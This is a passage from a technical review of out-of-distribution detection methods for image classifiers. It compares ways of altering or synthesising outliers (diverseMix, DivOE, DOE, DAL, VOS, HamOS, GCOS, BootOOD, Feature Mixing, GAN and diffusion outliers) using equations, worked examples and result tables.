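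Suppose three detectors are perfect on the surrogate outliers but disagree with $h^*$ on 5%, 12% and 30% of the inputs encountered in use. The last term is the largest of these, 30%. A more varied surrogate set lowers it to 12% if it includes outliers on which the third detector fails, but leaves it at 30% if the new outliers rule out only the first detector.

The paper applies this to blending by assuming that an even enough blend of outliers from two classes belongs to neither class. Blends then count as new kinds of outlier, although they may not resemble any input the classifier will receive.

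In practice, diverseMix gives more weight to the outlier that the network still finds more familiar. If $S(x)$ is a detection score that is high for familiar inputs, it blends $x_i$ and $x_j$ as

$$\hat x=a\,x_i+(1-a)\,x_j,\qquad a\sim\text{Beta}(\hat s_i\alpha,\hat s_j\alpha),\qquad \hat s_i=\frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T}+e^{S(x_j)/T}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much $a$ varies and $T$ how strongly the scores matter. The average value of $a$ is $\hat s_i$. With scores of 2 and 0 and $T=1$, the more familiar outlier makes up 88% of the blend on average.

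The clearest evidence for the method comes from experiments that all use the energy loss and differ only in how the outliers are altered. The table gives FPR95, with outliers from ImageNet-RC.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.69 | 19.94 |
| Changed colours | 8.83 | 24.36 |
| Pasting pieces of one outlier into another | 5.76 | 15.95 |
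| Ordinary blending | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

Adding noise to outliers or changing their colours made detection worse, so not every alteration helps. Both leave the subject of a picture unchanged, while blending two pictures creates an image that shows neither subject clearly.

The paper also tested the effect of outlier diversity on CIFAR-100. Performance stayed fairly stable when the number of outliers was reduced but all 1,000 categories were kept, and dropped significantly when categories were removed but the number of outliers was kept fixed, which agrees with the theory. diverseMix outperformed the earlier methods in both tests.

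### Changing the pixels of an outlier

DivOE, the method in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, starts from single outliers and looks for small changes that make the classifier more confident. It alters a share $r$ of the $n$ outliers in each batch and leaves the rest as they are. With $\ell(x')=H(\mathcal U;f(x'))$ as the outlier loss from OE, its objective for the outliers is

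$$\frac{1}{(1-r)n}\sum_{\text{unaltered}}\ell(x')\;+\;\frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{altered}}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x'+\delta)$$

The change $\delta$ has the same dimensions as the image, and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. To find $\delta$, DivOE computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this several times. If $\delta$ exceeds the limit, DivOE brings it back within the limit. The network then trains to make uniform predictions on both the altered and unaltered outliers.

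For example, the classifier of cats, dogs and horses may already give a photograph of a bus a nearly uniform prediction, so training on the photograph has almost no effect. DivOE changes the photograph's pixels until the classifier gives "horse" a higher probability than the other classes, which makes the photograph useful for training. ATOM alters half of its outliers in a similar way, but mainly to withstand attacks. DivOE aims to improve detection of ordinary inputs, so its changes can be large enough for a person to see.

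Compared with OE, DivOE lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the surrogate set. For an ImageNet classifier with a larger version of ImageNet as the surrogate set, it lowered FPR95 from 61.9% to 60.1%. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in each case. Altering every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than with OE, which suggests that the original outliers are still needed. Altering outliers by very large amounts removed most of the benefit.

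### Perturbing the network's weights

Changing each pixel by a limited amount produces only pictures that resemble the originals. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang and colleagues look for larger transformations by altering the network's weights, in a method called DOE. If a layer multiplies its input $v$ by a matrix of weights $W$, then

$$W(I+\alpha A)\,v=W(v+\alpha A v)$$

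where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is a matrix that describes the perturbation and $\alpha$ is its strength. Changing the weights on the left has the same effect as changing the layer's input on the right. For instance, a unit with weights of 2 and 1 turns an input of $(1,3)$ into 5. Raising the first weight by 10% gives 5.2, as would leaving the weights alone and raising the first input from 1 to 1.1.

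Perturbing every layer combines many such changes. Wang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving the original network inputs from a different distribution if all the eigenvalues of each $A$ are positive and every weight matrix is invertible. This theorem motivates the method but does not cover the networks that use it. An invertible matrix has as many outputs as inputs, but a CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 pixel values into ten logits, so its weight matrices cannot all be invertible.

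DOE trains the network on the perturbation that causes the most trouble. Its objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(W)+\lambda\max_{\lVert P\rVert\le1}\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{OE}}(W+\alpha P)-\min_{W'}\mathcal L_{\text{OE}}(W'+\alpha P)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss on ID data, $\mathcal L_{\text{OE}}$ is the loss on surrogate outliers and $P$ is the perturbation of the weights. The bracket is called regret. It is the difference between the outlier loss under the perturbation and the lowest loss that any weights could reach under the same perturbation. In principle, regret ignores errors that no network could avoid.

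As written, however, the second term in the bracket makes no difference to the choice of $P$. If $W'$ can take any value, so can $W'+\alpha P$, and the minimum is the same for every perturbation. The exact regret would therefore pick the same perturbation as the outlier loss. The practical algorithm does differ, because it replaces regret with an estimate based on a gradient. One training iteration has five steps:

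1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of surrogate outliers.
2. Set $P$ to zero and estimate the regret as $\big(\partial\mathcal L_{\text{OE}}/\partial\sigma\big)^2$ at $\sigma=1$, where $\sigma$ multiplies all the logits.
3. Compute the gradient of this estimate with respect to $P$, and scale it to length 1 to obtain a new $P$.
4. Average the new $P$ with those from earlier iterations, so that a single batch doesn't determine the perturbation.
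5. Compute the ID loss with the ordinary weights $W$ and the outlier loss with $W+\alpha P$, then update $W$ to reduce their weighted sum.

The estimate in the second step is large when the network is confident about an outlier. It is about 4.5 for a single outlier with logits of 4, 1 and 0, and zero for one with equal logits, because multiplying equal logits by the same number leaves the prediction uniform.

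Compared with OE, DOE reduced average FPR95 from 12.41% to 5.15% on CIFAR-10, from 45.68% to 25.38% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.80% to 59.83% on ImageNet. DOE uses the largest logit as its detection score instead of the largest probability, but Wang and colleagues report that it still separates outliers better than OE when both use the largest logit.

On CIFAR-100, adding random uniform noise to the weights lowered FPR95 to 32.5%, about two thirds of the improvement gained by finding the worst perturbation. Training on outliers with adversarially altered pixels gave an FPR95 of 45.2%, barely better than OE. This agrees with DivOE's finding that altering the pixels of every outlier doesn't help.

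### Searching around the surrogate distribution

In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and colleagues make the surrogate–test gap part of the objective. Their method, DAL, considers every distribution $D'$ within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the surrogate distribution $D_A$. It trains the network on the worst of them:

$$\min_w\Big[R_I(w)+\alpha\sup_{W(D',D_A)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{x\sim D'}\,\ell(x)\Big]$$

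As before, $w$ denotes the network's parameters, $R_I$ the loss on ID data, $\ell$ the outlier loss and $\alpha$ its weight. The Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, so if there are four outliers and $\rho$ is 1, the search may move one of them by 4 and leave the others where they are. DivOE instead limits the movement of each outlier separately.

It is impossible to search all these distributions directly, so DAL solves an equivalent problem that penalises movement with a weight $\gamma$. For each outlier, it maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the distance moved. It raises $\gamma$ when the average distance exceeds $\rho$ and lowers $\gamma$ when the average is below $\rho$. The search changes the features the network computes for an outlier, not its pixels.

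The method comes with a bound. With probability at least $1-4e^{-t}$, the trained parameters $\hat w$ satisfy

$$R_D(\hat w)\;\le\;\min_w R_D(w;\rho)+\alpha L\max\{W(D_O,D_A)-\rho,\,0\}+\epsilon(n,m;t)$$

$R_D(\hat w)$ is the combined loss on ID data and the outliers encountered in use, whose distribution is $D_O$. $R_D(w;\rho)$ is the same loss, but with the real outliers replaced by the worst distribution within $\rho$. The last term comes from having only $n$ ID examples and $m$ surrogate outliers, and under suitable conditions it shrinks as $n$ and $m$ grow. The result requires bounded losses, a distance that is a continuous metric, and an outlier loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the worst-case objective.

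The penalty for the gap is up to $\alpha L\rho$ smaller than in the bound for OE, but the first term is larger because it includes the worst case. Suppose $\alpha L$ is 0.1 and the gap is 7, so that OE has a penalty of 0.7. With $\rho=3$ the penalty falls to 0.4, but moving the outliers by an average of 3 can raise the outlier part of the first term by up to 0.3. Ignoring the sampling term, the total is therefore no worse than the bound for OE. It improves only if the network can limit that rise to less than 0.3.

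The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that DAL will detect more outliers than OE. It also doesn't help a developer choose $\rho$ in advance, since the gap depends on unknown outliers. Its assumptions don't fully match practice either, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and ten search steps may not find the worst change. In one experiment, a large $\rho$ combined with large search steps made training fail.

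With 80 Million Tiny Images as the surrogate set, DAL lowered average FPR95 from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 was much larger for house numbers (46.7% to 19.4%) than for scenes from Places365 (54.3% to 49.4%). In the same comparison, POEM, which selects outliers, averaged 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 34.8% on CIFAR-100. Altering outliers was therefore more effective than selecting them on CIFAR-100, the harder task, and about equally effective on CIFAR-10.

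### Can an altered outlier become an ID example?

MixOE deliberately creates images that are almost entirely ID, and it adjusts their targets to match. A blend with 95% of a cat photograph has a target of 97% for cat, so it hardly conflicts with the classification loss. By contrast, the blended images that did badly in the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues were all treated simply as outliers. Shinohara and colleagues warn that even with MixOE's targets, ambiguous blends can obscure the boundary between ID data and outliers.

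The diverseMix method assumes that a blend of two outliers from different classes, such as a bus and a bicycle, belongs to neither class. This doesn't rule out that the blend belongs to a class in the training data. That risk is probably small, because a blend of two outliers is unlikely to look like a clean photograph of, for example, a cat.

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* argues that an image's class is hard to change when DivOE starts its search from an outlier. The paper supports this with altered images that are visibly noisy but still show their original subjects. The claim is plausible because DivOE limits how much each outlier can change.

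The risk is harder to judge for DOE and DAL because neither produces a picture that a person could inspect. Wang and colleagues state that DOE assumes its transformed outliers remain valid ones. They consider this reasonable because their measure of regret does not require data that resemble ID examples in content or style. But a classifier is normally most confident on ID data, so a search for confident predictions may still produce data that resemble it. DAL has the same problem, and its main protection is the average limit $\rho$. Wang and colleagues regard closeness to the ID data as an advantage because it prepares the network for difficult outliers.

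A drop in ordinary accuracy would be one sign that altered outliers overlap with the ID examples. When *DivOE* retested DOE, accuracy fell from 94.5% with OE to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 75.4% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100. *AOE* also found accuracy losses for DOE and DAL. These losses don't prove overlap, because outliers can compete with a known class for the same features without belonging to it.

None of these methods removes in-distribution examples that are already in the surrogate set. For example, if cats are a training class, an overlooked cat image still shows a cat after a small change to its pixels.

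### How the methods compare outside their own papers

The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in that order, from four of the papers, which each tested several of the methods. Each row comes from the paper that introduced the method in its first column. The surrogate outliers came from Tiny ImageNet in the DOE and DivOE rows, from 80 Million Tiny Images in the DAL row, and from ImageNet-RC in the diverseMix row.

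| Paper | OE | MixOE | DOE | DAL | DivOE | diverseMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | 12.4 / 45.7 | 13.6 / 52.0 | 5.2 / 25.4 | – | – | – |
| DAL | 4.7 / 43.1 | – | 4.0 / 41.0 | 2.7 / 29.7 | – | – |
| DivOE | 13.8 / 27.7 | 13.6 / 35.3 | 7.4 / 30.7 | – | 11.7 / 24.8 | – |
| diverseMix | 9.7 / 19.5 | 14.5 / 27.7 | – | – | 11.4 / 18.9 | 1.9 / 8.5 |

Every new method beat OE in the paper that introduced it, but the advantage often shrank or disappeared in other papers. DOE's lead on CIFAR-100 fell from 20.3 points in its own paper to 2.2 points in the DAL paper. In the DivOE paper, DOE had a worse FPR95 than OE but a better AUROC (93.1% against 91.9%). In the diverseMix paper, DivOE was worse than OE on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100.

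MixOE was worse than OE in five of its six results here. The DivOE paper attributes MixOE's weakness on harder tasks to its design for fine-grained classes. On ImageNet-200, however, MixOE had a lower FPR95 than OE for far outliers (50.5% against 55.0%) and a higher one for near outliers (68.4% against 59.1%), the reverse of what its design would suggest. With diverseMix, FPR95 was 48.6% for far outliers and 59.8% for near ones.

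The results for OE itself range from 19.5% to 45.7% on CIFAR-100, a wider spread than the gain from any of the new methods. Differences in surrogate outliers don't fully explain this spread, because the DOE and DivOE papers both used Tiny ImageNet. The two papers tested on different outliers, and only the DOE paper included house numbers. A developer therefore needs to compare an altered set with the original using the same network and validation outliers.

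The methods can also complement each other. Adding DivOE's pixel changes to DOE lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 30.7% to 20.3%, lower than with either method alone, while accuracy stayed at 71.4%.

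## Can outliers be made in a network's feature space without collecting any?

A developer with no suitable outlier images can make artificial outliers from the ID data alone, using the network's features. An image's features are the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes for it, and each possible list is a point in the feature space. Images of one class usually lie near one another in this space, which leaves empty regions around and between the classes where the developer can place the outliers.

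Sampling outliers in feature space takes little compute because the space has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. A typical Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 128 features. With ten classes, the last layer needs only 1,280 multiplications to compute the logits from a sampled feature vector, whereas a real outlier has to pass through every earlier layer first. An artificial feature vector also doesn't have to correspond to a realistic image.

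### Virtual outlier synthesis

Du and colleagues introduced virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) in 2022. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples virtual outliers from the tails, where ID features are rare. It computes the energy score of each real or virtual feature vector and learns to convert that score into a probability $p$ that the vector is ID. The loss is $-\log p$ for a real feature vector and $-\log(1-p)$ for a virtual outlier, so training separates the two groups by energy instead of requiring uniform predictions on outliers.

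The likelihood threshold sets how difficult the outliers are. Suppose the network has only two features, and the cat class forms a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the density is $e^{-r^2/2}$ times its peak. VOS keeps a sample only if the density at its location is below the threshold.

| Threshold, as a share of peak density | Distance of the threshold from the centre | Median distance of the samples kept |
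|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 2.45 | 2.72 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 0.0001% | 5.26 | 5.39 |

In two dimensions, the share of real cat features beyond the threshold equals the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, half of the real cat features lie in the region that VOS treats as outliers, so contamination is heavy. With 0.0001%, the outliers are so far out that the network can soon reject them easily. The samples always cluster just outside the threshold because the density falls so steeply.

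With 128 features, though, a typical real example in a round Gaussian cloud lies 11.3 standard deviations from the centre, and the farthest 1% lie beyond 13.0. A virtual outlier from that tail is therefore only about 15% farther out than a typical real example. This may be why Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, found that VOS placed its outliers too close to the ID data.

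### Two objections to VOS

Real features may not be Gaussian. If black dogs and white dogs form two separate clumps, a single Gaussian fitted to both has its peak in the gap between them. VOS then never samples the gap, even though it contains no dogs and an unfamiliar animal's features might fall there. Karzanov and Detyniecki support this objection with a flattened map of the feature space, where some classes look round and others elongated. This evidence is weak because such maps distort shapes and an elongated cloud can still be Gaussian.

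An outlier sampled for one class can also fall inside a neighbouring class. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the dogs are centred 4 units to the right of the cats. With a threshold of 1%, an outlier sampled to the right of the cats typically lies 3.26 units from their centre, which is less than one standard deviation from the centre of the dogs. Unless VOS also checks the outlier's density under the dog distribution, it trains the network to reject dogs.

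The other objection is that feature outliers barely train the earlier layers. A virtual outlier drawn from stored statistics is a fixed list of numbers, so its loss depends only on the weights that come after it and has zero gradient for the layers that compute features from images. The ID half of the VOS loss still changes those layers, but it uses only ID images.

Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives a fox almost the same features as a dog. Training on a photograph of the fox with OE can change the earlier layers until they respond to what distinguishes the two animals. A virtual outlier can't do this, because the difference is already lost in the features that reach the last layer. How much this limitation matters is uncertain, because the experiments on these methods measure only overall detection performance.

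### HamOS: a walk between the classes

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the Gaussian with a random walk. Their method, HamOS, adds a small extra network that projects the features onto a sphere of radius 1. For a pair of nearby classes $u$ and $v$, it samples points $z$ on this sphere with a target density proportional to

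$$P(z)=\tfrac12\big(\lVert z-u_{(k)}\rVert+\lVert z-v_{(k)}\rVert\big)$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example of class $u$ to $z$, and $v_{(k)}$ is the same for class $v$. The density is high where both classes are far away, and it requires no assumption about their shape.

The walk is a Markov chain, so each outlier is computed from the one before:

1. Start at the midpoint between the centres of the two classes.
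2. Give the point a random push, and let it travel over the sphere in several small steps. The slope of $-\log P$ steers it towards higher density, much as gravity steers a ball downhill.
3. Accept the new position with a probability that depends on how well the steps conserved the total energy, the sum of $-\log P$ and the energy of motion. With small steps, the method accepts nearly every position.
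4. Reject the position anyway if it lies too deep inside a known class.
5. Repeat from the current position and keep the points visited as outliers.

This procedure, called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves farther between samples than an ordinary random walk, so successive outliers differ more. Li and Zhang stop the chain before it matches the target density because they want outliers of varying difficulty, including the hard ones near the start of the chain.

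A small example shows why the fourth step is essential. Suppose each class is a single point on a circle of radius 1, with the cats at 0°, the dogs at 90° and the horses at 225°. For the pair of cats and dogs, $P$ is 0.77 at the midpoint and 0.71 at the cats, so the target density does little to keep the walk out of the cat class. $P$ is highest at the horses, where it reaches 1.85.

HamOS prevents this by estimating the density of every known class at the new position. It accepts the position only if the highest of these densities is less than $e^{\delta}$ times the highest at the midpoint, where $\delta$ is a margin the developer sets. With $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about 11% above the highest density at the midpoint.

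Training then combines the classification loss, a contrastive loss called CIDER that pulls the features of each class together, and a loss on the outliers. The outlier loss is meant to make every known class unlikely, but the printed formula is the negative of the OE loss and would reward confident predictions on outliers, so the experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

The table shows FPR95, the percentage of outliers accepted as ID. The CIFAR tests used digits, house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes as outliers. NPOS is an earlier method that samples feature outliers without assuming the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

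| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | 32.2 | 59.8 | – |
| VOS | 42.4 | 58.6 | 46.0 |
| NPOS | 14.4 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| HamOS | 10.5 | 46.7 | 44.6 |

HamOS uses the same contrastive loss as CIDER, so comparing the two best shows what the outliers contribute. Adding the outliers lowered FPR95 by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. VOS did worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, where its results had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. HamOS lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a point on each CIFAR dataset. It took about as long to train as VOS and NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet.

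### Bounding the difficulty from both sides

HamOS keeps outliers from entering a class but sets no direct limit on how easy they may be. Karzanov and Detyniecki set both limits in geometrically constrained outlier synthesis (GCOS). For each class, they use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary most. They set aside the directions that together account for 90% of the variance and build outliers along the remaining ones:

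$$z_{\text{ood}}=\mu\pm\alpha v$$

Here $\mu$ is the class mean, $v$ is a direction in which the class hardly varies, and $\alpha$ is the distance to move. The class has few examples far from its mean along $v$, so a short move in that direction is enough to leave the class.

To choose $\alpha$, GCOS scores how unusual a point is by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the sum of the squared deviations in each principal direction, each divided by the variance in that direction. It computes this score for each example in a held-out calibration set of ID examples and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles. A binary search finds the two values of $\alpha$ that would give an outlier these scores, and GCOS picks a random value between them.

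Suppose a class is Gaussian with two features, whose standard deviations are 3 and 0.5. The two percentiles are then 5.99 and 9.21. GCOS places its outliers between 1.22 and 1.52 units from the mean along the narrow direction. Outliers with the same scores along the wide direction would lie between 7.3 and 9.1 units away.

These limits control the score, which is only one measure of difficulty. With 128 Gaussian features, an outlier that deviates in only one direction must lie 12.5 standard deviations out to reach the 95th percentile of the score, and 13.0 to reach the 99th. A real example reaches the same score through small deviations in many directions and would almost never be 12 standard deviations out in any one of them. A network could therefore distinguish the outlier from real examples very easily using that one direction.

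The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a p-value by ranking it among calibration scores. If 3 of 99 calibration examples score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is $(1+3)/(1+99)=4\%$. A detector that rejects p-values of 5% or less is guaranteed to wrongly reject at most 5% of ID inputs, provided the new inputs and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. GCOS breaks this condition during training because the network changes in response to the calibration set, so the percentiles are a sensible rule for placing outliers but lack this guarantee.

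The researchers also tried a true conformal test after training, using a separate calibration set, with mixed results. On dog breeds, its AUROC was 50% with two of their losses and 2.4% with their main one. They suggest the calibration sets were too small, since a class with 19 calibration examples can't produce a p-value below 5%. Coarse p-values would explain the 50% but not the 2.4%, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A reversed score is a more likely cause of the 2.4%, because the energy-based score printed for the main loss lacks the minus sign that a measure of strangeness needs.

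GCOS did much better when it used the ordinary energy score for detection. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first from the main comparison and then averaged over five runs of GCOS.

| ID data | Test outliers | No outliers | VOS | GCOS | GCOS, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | The same digits in other colours | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
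| Intact objects (MVTec-AD) | Defective objects | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Retinas, by severity of one disease | Other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Mean | | 84.6 | 86.2 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The five-run averages are lower than the main results on three of the four datasets, and on digits and dogs they are also lower than VOS's result. The overall lead over VOS remains, but it comes from the defective objects and the retinas. The coloured digits test covariate shift, because the classes stay the same.

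GCOS showed little or no advantage on more familiar benchmarks. With 100 ImageNet classes, its average AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 94.1% for VOS. The two tied at 90.8% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, GCOS scored 78.5% and Gaussian outliers scored 80.8%. These experiments did not include OE with real outliers.

Making the outliers adds training time, which grows with the number of classes. It took 36 milliseconds per batch with 10 classes, 380 milliseconds with 100 and 3.8 seconds with 1,000. At about 1,600 batches per epoch, it adds roughly ten minutes to each epoch with 100 classes.

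### BootOOD: mixing the features of known classes

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class converge towards the class mean, and the class means become equally distant from their common centre and separated by equal angles. BootOOD first trains an ordinary classifier until neural collapse occurs, which took about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet-200.

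It then makes pseudo-outliers by mixing the features of two ID images from different classes, $h=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$. If $m$ is the distance of the class means from the centre and $C$ the number of classes, a mixture of two class means lies at a distance of

$$m\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\Big)}$$

With ten classes, an equal mixture of two classes lies $0.67m$ from the centre, and a mixture of 90% and 10% lies $0.89m$ from it. Pseudo-outliers are therefore always closer to the centre than the classes they come from. BootOOD reinforces this difference by training their features towards smaller target distances, and it also penalises features that point in the same direction as a known class. It uses an extra output layer to help with this during training and discards the layer afterwards.

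BootOOD partly avoids the objection about earlier layers. It computes each mixture from the features of two images in the current batch, so the loss on the mixture can train the layers that processed those images. But both images show known classes, so those layers still never process an unfamiliar image.

Unlike the main experiments on HamOS and GCOS, this study includes OE with real outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the test outliers came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are close to the training data. BootOOD accepted 31.3% of them as ID, compared with 19.7% for OE, and its AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 94.1% for OE. BootOOD had higher classification accuracy, at 95.1% compared with 94.2%.

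Wang, Qin and colleagues report that BootOOD beat every method in their comparison on CIFAR-100, including OE, and accepted 51.0% of near outliers. This is hard to reconcile with *AOE*, where OE accepted only 30.7% with the same type of network and near outliers from the same two sources. A difference in method is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the two papers agree closely on OE's result for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, BootOOD accepted 53.0% of near outliers and OE in *AOE* accepted 52.6%, but real outliers had hardly helped there either.

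The choice of detection score is a further problem. BootOOD's results use the length of the feature vector on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the prediction on CIFAR-100 and the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-200. The method is designed to control feature length, yet using length as the score on CIFAR-100 gave an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 62.3%, worse than the 53.5% of an ordinary classifier. The researchers say they chose each score using only ID validation data, but such data can't directly show how well a score detects outliers.

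### Feature Mixing for paired sensors

Liu and colleagues propose an even simpler method, Feature Mixing, for paired sensors, where collections of outliers are scarce. A self-driving car, for example, may combine a camera with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The network computes one list of features for each sensor and joins the two lists. Feature Mixing picks $N$ random positions in each list and swaps the values at those positions between the lists.

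For example, let the camera features be (5, 1, 0, 2) and the lidar features (0, 3, 7, 1). With $N=1$, the method might swap the 5 and the 7, giving (7, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 5, 1). The network then trains to make uniform predictions on the swapped features, as in OE.

The number $N$ sets the difficulty, since swapping more values usually moves the outlier farther from the original. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance moved is at most $\sqrt{2N}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between any camera feature and any lidar feature. In the example, the outlier moves by 2.8 and the limit is 9.9. But the outlier may not move at all, as when every swapped value is zero, and the method would then train the network to be unsure about a real ID example. The paper's argument that the outliers fall in unlikely regions depends on the two sensors having different average features.

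The table gives FPR95 in per cent. NP-Mix is an earlier method for paired data that mixes features using neighbouring classes. In the driving tests, the network labels each lidar point. The outliers are vehicles in the two real datasets (SemanticKITTI and nuScenes) and unusual objects in simulated scenes (CARLA-OOD). The action test uses video and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves.

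| Test | No outliers | NP-Mix | Feature Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 53.4 | 48.6 | 38.1 |
| nuScenes | 47.6 | 41.7 | 40.5 |
| CARLA-OOD | 98.8 | 41.8 | 25.9 |
| Human actions (HMDB51) | 29.7 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

Feature Mixing did best on every test, with little change in performance on known classes. But the two real driving datasets are less demanding than they look, because the researchers removed the vehicle labels from the training data but left the vehicles in the scenes, so the earlier layers had already processed them. The simulated set avoids this problem but has only 245 scenes. The researchers compared Feature Mixing only with other ways of making outliers, not with OE on real ones.

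Feature Mixing is also fast. It made 2,048 outliers, each with 4,352 features, in 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for NP-Mix and 152 seconds for VOS, so working in feature space isn't always fast. VOS fits Gaussians to the features, and the covariance matrix has about 16,000 entries for 128 features but about 19 million for 4,352.

### What is saved and what is lost

Making outliers from features avoids the work of collecting and cleaning images. For paired sensors and rare faults, this may be the only practical option. Ordinary accuracy also held up well in most of these experiments.

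How much detection suffers seems to depend on the test outliers. For far outliers, the results in HamOS and *AOE* can be roughly compared, because the two papers' ordinary classifiers performed almost equally well on similar test sets. HamOS accepted 10.5% of far outliers on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, while OE with real pictures accepted 13.1% and 54.8%. The networks and detection scores differ, but the real pictures had no clear advantage. On near outliers, OE did much better than BootOOD on CIFAR-10. Part of that lead may come from a small gap between the surrogates and the test outliers, as in *AOE*.

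More fundamentally, feature outliers can only vary what the network already represents. If a classifier of cats, dogs and horses has learned to ignore backgrounds, no point in its feature space corresponds to a new background, however widely the method samples. As with DOE and DAL, a person also can't inspect the outliers to check for known classes. Some real outliers are still useful for validation, because someone has to choose the likelihood threshold, the margin, the number of swaps and the detection score.

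## Can image generators supply outliers of the right difficulty?

People can't check feature outliers by eye, and outliers drawn from stored features don't train a network's earlier layers. Generated images avoid both problems because people can view them and they enter the network like any other image. They are harder to make, though, because the generator has to produce images that resemble the training data closely enough to be informative but show none of its classes.

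### The first attempts

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One generates pictures, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) adapted this idea to generate pictures near a classifier's decision boundary, while training the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them.

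In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues compared generated images with real outliers. They trained one CIFAR classifier without outliers and another alongside a GAN, then fine-tuned the second with real outliers. The table gives percentages. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

| ID data | Measure | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN, then real outliers |
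|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The GAN's images raised AUROC slightly on both datasets, but they also increased false alarms at the strict threshold on CIFAR-10. Real outliers helped far more. The GAN probably contributed little to the results in the last column, since real outliers alone brought FPR95 on CIFAR-10 down to 9.5% in the main 2018 experiments.

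The result was probably weak partly because the GAN learned from the CIFAR training images alone, so it had no source of other subjects. The test was also stricter than in the original 2017 study, which trained and tuned a new network for each set of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for every test. GANs of that period were also unreliable, and the researchers left out Tiny ImageNet, Places365 and text because the generator couldn't produce them stably.

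The GAN method did even worse in a later comparison on 100 ImageNet classes (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dream the Impossible*). It accepted 85.4% of outliers as ID, compared with 48.1% for an ordinary classifier, and classification accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.5%.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

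$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

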